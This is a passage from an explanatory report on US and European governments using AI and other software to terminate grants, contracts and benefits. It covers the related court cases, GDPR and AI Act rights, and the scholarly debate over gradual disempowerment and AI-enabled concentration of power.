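Grantees have done better when they asked courts to stop a policy than when they asked for money. On 7 August 2026 an appeals court blocked the mass freeze on grants from the Biden-era climate and infrastructure laws but held that agencies can't be forced to pay out the grants (Guillén, *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*, 2026). Earlier in the year another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, ruled that a district judge had gone too far by ordering the government to restore access to grant funds immediately. The Ninth Circuit let a different funding case proceed because the plaintiffs had not asked for back pay or a guarantee of future money.

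On 16 November, the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal in the University of California researchers' case. The grants at issue came from NSF and the National Endowment for the Humanities (The Dispute Index, *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts*, 2026). The refusal left in place a Ninth Circuit ruling that ending grants over DEI probably violated the First Amendment. No justice publicly dissented (ABC News, *Supreme Court rebuffs Trump administration appeal over DEI funding cuts*, 2026), and the lawsuit continues.

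A refusal to hear a case does not mean that the Supreme Court agrees with the lower court, and it does not bind the Second Circuit. At a hearing on an Illinois nonprofit's education grants, Seventh Circuit judges questioned whether the cuts were viewpoint discrimination (Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts*). Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) reports that the government's lawyers in Harvard's case concentrated on which court has jurisdiction. If the appeals courts disagree, the Supreme Court will be more likely to take a case.

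None of these rulings settles what happens when an agency screens grants before paying them. McMahon wrote that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future funding, and NIH would describe its text scan as doing that. Researchers filed a class action against NIH's screening in September 2026. One of them, the Stanford surgeon Arghavan Salles, says she can no longer describe her work accurately because words such as "gender" would be flagged (ACLU's *Researchers Challenge NIH Screening of Grants for Disfavored Viewpoints* (2026)). Applicants who reword their proposals in advance have no termination notice to challenge in court.

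### Contractors and the people a program serves

A contractor has little chance of getting its contract back. The government may end a contract for convenience, so proving that the tool misread the contract usually doesn't matter legally. The contractor would have to show something like bad faith, which courts very rarely find. If it disagrees with the contracting officer about the settlement, it can appeal to a board of contract appeals or to the Court of Federal Claims.

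The people who relied on the contractor's work have even less power to challenge a termination. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), residents of a Philadelphia nursing home wanted a hearing before the government stopped paying the home to care for them, arguing that a forced move could endanger their health. The Supreme Court held that they had no right to a hearing because the decision harmed them only indirectly. They kept their own benefits and could use them at another approved home.

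Under that reasoning, a veteran whose clinic loses the contractor that maintained its patient lifts would probably have no right to a hearing, and neither would the volunteers in a University of Pittsburgh study of Alzheimer's disease. Ann Cohen, who works on the study, said in the ACLU's announcement that losing its NIH money had forced her team to cancel appointments abruptly and had kept participants from receiving promised results. People who use a service can sometimes sue if a statute requires the agency to provide it, but they need money and a lawyer, and they first have to find out why the service stopped.

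### European rights to a human and an explanation

European law regulates the automated decision itself, whatever kind of payment it affects. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorizes. Under the first two, the person can still insist on human intervention and contest the decision. Public agencies mostly rely on the third, which requires the authorizing law to include suitable safeguards, but not necessarily those two.

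A 2023 ruling by the European Union's Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign off on each decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused someone a loan because of a low score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same logic, a benefits office's risk score could count as an automated decision if officials nearly always follow it.

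The EU's Court of Justice clarified the right to an explanation in February 2025, in a case involving the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of how the system had used her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much to disclose. Under this rule, Idaho could not simply have refused to provide the information, and a Robodebt recipient would have learned that using their real fortnightly earnings eliminated the debt.

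The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act applies even if a person made the final decision. From December 2027, it will therefore cover some benefit cases that Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover. The GDPR can still apply to the simple rule-based software that the AI Act excludes.

Like the AI Act, the GDPR protects only individuals. If a European agency repeated the humanities review, a writer with a personal fellowship could argue under *SCHUFA* that officials had drawn strongly on a chatbot's answer about her project. Organizations such as the Boston Symphony Orchestra and companies with contracts could not make that argument. Neither could a museum's visitors, because the agency would have made no decision about them and used none of their data.

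## Whether these cases show a gradual handover of state decisions to AI

A government could hand its decisions to AI without anyone choosing to. Each office might adopt a tool to save time, let go of the staff who did the work, and find a few years later that it could not manage without the tool. Researchers disagree about how likely this is, who would gain from it and whether it would be bad. Terminations are good cases for studying this because errors do real harm, and lawsuits and inquiries have shown in unusual detail how officials made the decisions.

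### Discretion before language models

Concern about a gradual handover predates the current software. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, described how computers had changed the Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. At first, caseworkers read each file and could use their own judgment. Later, they filled in fields on a screen, and the program limited the possible answers. Eventually, the computer handled ordinary cases from start to finish. When a roadside camera recorded a speeding car, the system matched the plate to an owner and sent the fine. The remaining employees built the system, managed it or answered questions from the public.

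Discretion, an official's freedom to judge a case, moved to the people who turned the law into code. A programmer who had to define "living at home" settled the question for every student, often without a legislature or court reviewing the choice. Bovens and Zouridis saw that this could make decisions less arbitrary, but also rigid in cases the designers had not foreseen.

Several of the benefit systems closely fit the account of a gradual handover. Arkansas replaced its nurses' judgment with a formula, and the designers of Robodebt decided hundreds of thousands of cases at once when they chose to average incomes.

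Language models extend this kind of automation to work that used to require a person to read documents, such as grant descriptions, contracts and regulations. Earlier designers needed rules that could be applied to fields in a database, which worked for speeding fines but not for history grants. Designers also no longer need a large project to build such a tool. Lavingia had a first version of his on his second day.

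Designers can now automate a decision without fully specifying the rule. Michigan's programmers had to define a mismatch before their program could run, whereas ChatGPT returned an answer even though Fox never defined DEI. Some of the discretion that Bovens and Zouridis saw moving to designers therefore passes to the model, which relies on associations it learned in training and that nobody chose for this purpose. This transfer of authority is real but small, because Fox could have reversed it by adding a definition to the prompt.

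### States that need people less

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a much broader argument about what they called "gradual disempowerment". They argued that states have reason to serve their people because governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and economies need workers. A state that treats its people very badly therefore damages itself. If AI can do the same work better or more cheaply, governments and companies will adopt it to avoid falling behind rivals, and each replacement will make sense on its own.

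A state that needs people less has less reason to look after them, and people who no longer do the work can't threaten to stop doing it. These losses also reinforce one another, as when people who earn little have less political influence to protect their incomes. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit condenses the argument to the claim that when human thinking "ceases to be useful", people should expect economies and states to drift away from human interests.

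The terminations of 2025 are poor evidence of a gradual handover of state decisions to AI. DOGE used a language model at the veterans' department because a president had ordered cuts and set a deadline, and a few newcomers turned to software to make them. The model was not chosen for reading contracts better than contracting officers did, and no competitor forced the department to use it.

Some slower changes look more like the argument, but the steps happen in a different order. HUD lost more than a quarter of its staff before it planned its AI invoice checks, and the veterans' department was already planning deep staff cuts when Lavingia wrote his tool. In both places, political leaders decided on the cuts before better software had made the staff unnecessary. Cutting staff first can leave an agency dependent on software whether or not the software is any good.

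Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, doubts that everyone would lose influence together. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that even if wages vanished, some people would still own capital and hold office, and they could ask honest AI advisers whether they were losing control. His conclusion depends on alignment, meaning that AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend. If engineers achieve this, he guesses that the disempowerment of all humans is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He finds it more plausible that most people would gradually lose influence while a small group kept theirs.

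Defenders of the argument reply that a person can keep a title long after losing its power. HMRC acts in the King's name, but the King has no say in whose child benefit it suspends. McDonald's name at the bottom of the humanities notices is a more recent example. The royal example also partly undercuts the argument, though, because English kings lost much of their power in a conflict with Parliament that nobody could have missed and that led to the execution of Charles I.

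Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the theory lacks conflict. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the resistance that disruptive technologies usually meet. He borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

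There was plenty of resistance in these cases. Veterans' department officials got the February cuts reversed overnight, San Francisco's supervisors restored reports, grantees sued, and the Dutch government resigned. But the resistance was often slow. Michigan's automatic fraud findings ran for 22 months, Australia's unlawful cancellations for 27 months, and Robodebt for more than four years. These delays also weaken Davidson's suggestion that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, because people dealt with these problems only after the software had taken money from many of them.

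Resistance also depends on people noticing a loss, which is much less likely with a repealed safety rule than with a stopped payment.

Jedlička also points out that people respond to what they believe a technology can do, so even a wrong belief has consequences. In DOGE's case, agency leaders who thought software could sort tens of thousands of contracts in 30 days had less reason to object to the deadline, although Lavingia himself doubted that it could.

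### Fewer people who can refuse

A leader who wants to abuse power usually needs help. *AI-enabled coups*, by Davidson and his co-authors, points out that even dictators rely on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to carry out policy. Those people can stall, leak, resign or refuse, and a leader who can give their work to AI needs fewer of them. The report is about systems that outperform the best human experts in areas such as weapons development and strategy, which are far more capable than a chatbot giving 120-character answers. But weaker systems could still make a leader somewhat less dependent on other people, even without a coup.

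Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, applies a similar argument to the American presidency. Under the "unitary executive" theory, the Constitution gives the president control of the entire executive branch, but no president has been able to exercise that control in detail because one person cannot supervise so many officials. Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that AI could remove this obstacle. DiNapoli (2026), replying in Lawfare, quotes his claim that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional". In the Executive Functions interview *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Rozenshtein discussed automated systems that might serve as a presidential "oracle" across the agencies, giving officials the president's presumed answers to their questions.

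He also expects AI to concentrate power through emergency powers, near-perfect automated enforcement of the law, and propaganda, according to his abstract for the Law and Technology Workshop (2025).

DOGE's motives fit this account, since Cavanaugh wanted to move before employees could resist. But ChatGPT played only a small part in the humanities terminations, because by the earlier estimate roughly 95 percent of them would have happened without it. Fox and Cavanaugh got past the staff by using an outside email account and, with McDonald's permission, his name.

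DOGE also had a language model at the veterans' department, and a longer list of targets, but by March the department's leaders were ignoring most of the list. Lavingia could only hand over a list, while Fox could send the notices. An outsider who controls only the classification still needs the staff's cooperation, unlike one who controls the notices or the payment system. For anyone worried about concentrated power, access to the notice and payment systems is therefore probably more important to watch than access to chatbots.

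The model did generate reasons, and that may matter more in future. Officials slow a leader down partly because each decision needs a justification, and a thousand justifications take weeks to write. A language model can write them in an afternoon. At the endowment this backfired, because many of the reasons were absurd and some showed that a project had been labeled "DEI" only because of the people it concerned. A better model could have written sensible-sounding paragraphs about budget priorities, and the plaintiffs would have had a much harder case.

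Some lawyers want Congress to act before that happens. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) predict that AI "will come for the federal workforce" under this administration or a later one. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes that the executive branch get congressional approval before it uses advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Congress would then hold some of the power to refuse that officials might lose. The proposal would probably not have stopped the humanities review, because few people would have counted history grants among those functions and Fox needed only a chatbot and a spreadsheet.

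### A tool like any other

Ascher sees the humanities case as officials misusing a tool and a court holding them to account, not as a transfer of power to AI. He thinks the serious mistake is treating a language model as a source of authority or expertise, which is tempting because a model, unlike a pen or a legal database, can give reasons for its answers. For instance, ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum because the museum wanted to create an "inclusive and impactful experience". He thinks a task may be unsuitable for a model if officials can't practicably check the model's output.

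The documented failures support him. Each one happened because a person chose a bad criterion, cut off the text, set an impossible deadline or acted without authority. Software without AI also did some of the worst damage. A ban on language models would not have prevented Robodebt or any of Michigan's false fraud findings.

Ordinary failures can still be hard to fix. Australia repeated Michigan's averaging error two years later, and some American states could make it again with Medicaid in 2027. Good management would have prevented these failures, but governments have repeatedly failed to provide it, even when the software was far simpler than a language model.

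Under Ascher's condition, HUD should not have used a model to judge costs and benefits at all, because its staff could not have properly checked those judgments in the two weeks they had.

### When handing over would be an improvement

Davidson also asks why handing decisions to AI should count as a loss. He writes that human officials can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that it could be "a grave mistake" to keep aligned AI from deciding if it did better in all these respects.

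People made bad decisions in these cases without software. Dutch investigators, for example, treated all of a childcare agency's customers as suspects. A benefit claimant who has waited months for an overworked office to respond might reasonably prefer a good automated system.

The child protection trial is fairly strong evidence that software can help officials. The evidence for letting software make the final decision is much weaker, and Michigan's fraud findings were least likely to hold up when the computer had made them alone. But Michigan's program only followed fixed rules, so we can learn little from its record about what the best models of 2026 could do with a complete file and enough time, and no government in these cases has tried that.

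A harder problem for Davidson's argument is whose intentions the AI should follow. ChatGPT did more or less what Fox wanted. A system that answered to McDonald would have spared the projects he called harmless, and one that followed the humanities statute, as McMahon read it, would have refused the task. Each system could be perfectly aligned with someone's intentions, and making the model more capable does not settle whose intentions should decide. A more capable model working for Fox might have ended the same grants and documented the decisions better.

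Davidson suggests that each person could have an AI that represents their political interests. In a modest precedent, San Francisco supervisor Myrna Melgar used one piece of software to question a very long bill that another had helped produce.

### Signs of a real handover

Four signs would separate a handover from the ordinary use of software:

- The tool sets the criterion, so officials find out what the rule is by looking at the output.
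- Nobody can explain a result or override it.
- The staff who could do the work without the tool are gone.
- The system runs continuously, so nobody has to decide to use it again.

The scores below are judgments, and the staff column is the least certain because agencies rarely report who could still do the work by hand.

| Case | Sets the criterion | No explanation or override | Staff gone | Runs continuously |
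|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' contracts | Partly | No | No | No |
| Humanities grants | Partly | No | No | No |
| HUD regulations | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| San Francisco reports | No | No | No | No |
| NIH text scan | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Michigan fraud findings | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Robodebt | No | Partly | Unclear | Yes |
| Dutch risk scores | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
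| Arkansas care hours | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| HMRC child benefit | No | No | Partly | Partly |

No case shows all four signs, and continuous running is the only sign that any case fully shows. Fox could overrule ChatGPT and did so hundreds of times, ending grants for which it had answered "No". McDonald could not overrule Fox, but that was one person's power over another rather than a handover to AI.

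Several of the "partly" scores reflect a gap between the people who handle cases and the people who could explain or change the system. NIH staff can clear a flagged project but have not received the list of words used to flag it. Dutch officials could decide in a parent's favor without learning what had raised the parent's score. Michigan claimants could appeal, but no examiner reviewed most findings before the program issued a notice.

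The language models had the most room to set their own criteria, but officials ran them on one list over a few weeks and then stopped. The benefit systems ran for years, mostly on written rules. If an agency gave a model a vague question and ran it on every payment, mistakes would accumulate with no definition to check them against. HUD's planned invoice checks would run continuously, but nothing public suggests that the question will be that vague.

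Staff can lose the ability to do a job long before their agency adopts AI. The Agriculture Department is replacing an old payroll system that serves hundreds of thousands of federal employees, partly because few programmers still understand its code. An agency could test how far it depends on a tool by turning it off for a week each year and seeing whether the work still gets done.

### Contract bids, a virtual minister and agents

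Governments are also using AI in decisions to award public money. In late July 2026, Trax International, a defense contractor, sued the Army over a roughly $450 million contract for support services at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Trax alleges that the Army used AI to evaluate the bids and that the AI invented a flaw in Trax's proposal, according to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026).

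Evaluators marked Trax down for planning to move existing workers to the new contract by mirroring the range's organization. Trax says its proposal mentions mirroring only once, in a different section, and the Army has conceded the mistake. Language models can invent details like this, but a tired evaluator could also have mixed up two sections, so the mistake alone does not show that AI was involved.

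Although Trax had bid about $29.4 million less than the winner, Southwest Range Services, GAO held in *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) that an erroneous sentence about Trax was harmless because the official who chose the winner had not relied on it. He had relied on Southwest Range's strengths, including five "significant" ones to Trax's one. Who or what identified those strengths therefore matters more than who wrote the erroneous sentence.

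The Army says that the deciding official did not use AI. Trax replies that the official adopted the findings of an evaluation board, and that the Army "refused to say" whether the board had used it, according to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency*. If Trax is right, a person made the award and software may have written the reasons for it, much as at the humanities endowment. No acquisition rule specifically limits the use of AI to evaluate bids. An earlier bidder, Salient CRGT, made a similar accusation against another defense agency, but GAO treated the claim as abandoned and never ruled on it.

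Albania has made the boldest announcement. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama named Diella, a virtual assistant from the government's online services portal, as minister in charge of public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. The appointment decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so a human politician still answers for the results. It is unclear whether Diella has ever chosen a winning bid. Corruption also remains possible because the people who write the software's criteria can be bribed, and Bovens and Zouridis would have examined those people first.

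American plans for AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, hand over less. The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal computer systems, announced several AI projects this autumn. *New TMF investments* (Will, 2026) reports that the State Department is getting $17.3 million for agents that handle help-desk requests and assist with research and scenario planning. Employees will also be able to build their own agents. The Transportation Department will use AI to sort complaints about airlines and find duplicates. Both departments promise that a person will review every automated decision. That is probably enough for a misfiled complaint, although the reviews will take up some of the time the software is supposed to save.

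The Agriculture Department's $10 million project comes closer to a decision with legal effect. It will merge ten environmental review systems and use AI to identify applications that qualify for the fastest review. The department expects to process about 78 percent of those applications in "near real time" instead of over weeks or months. Will mentions no promise of human review for them, and a person could not review much at that speed. A mistake would usually let a project through with too little review, so the applicant would have no reason to complain, and the neighbors might not hear about the project until construction began.

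The federal inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI in April 2026, about half in operation or on trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. This total does not measure how much authority has moved to AI, because a help-desk agent and a tool that picks out grants to end each count as one use.

Staffing may be a better sign of whether decisions are being handed over to AI. The Agriculture Department expects its project to save 1.8 million hours of work a year, or about 865 full-time jobs. If it moves those employees to difficult applications, they will still know how to do a review when the software gets one wrong. If it cuts the jobs, it may have to trust the software because few people will be left who can check it.
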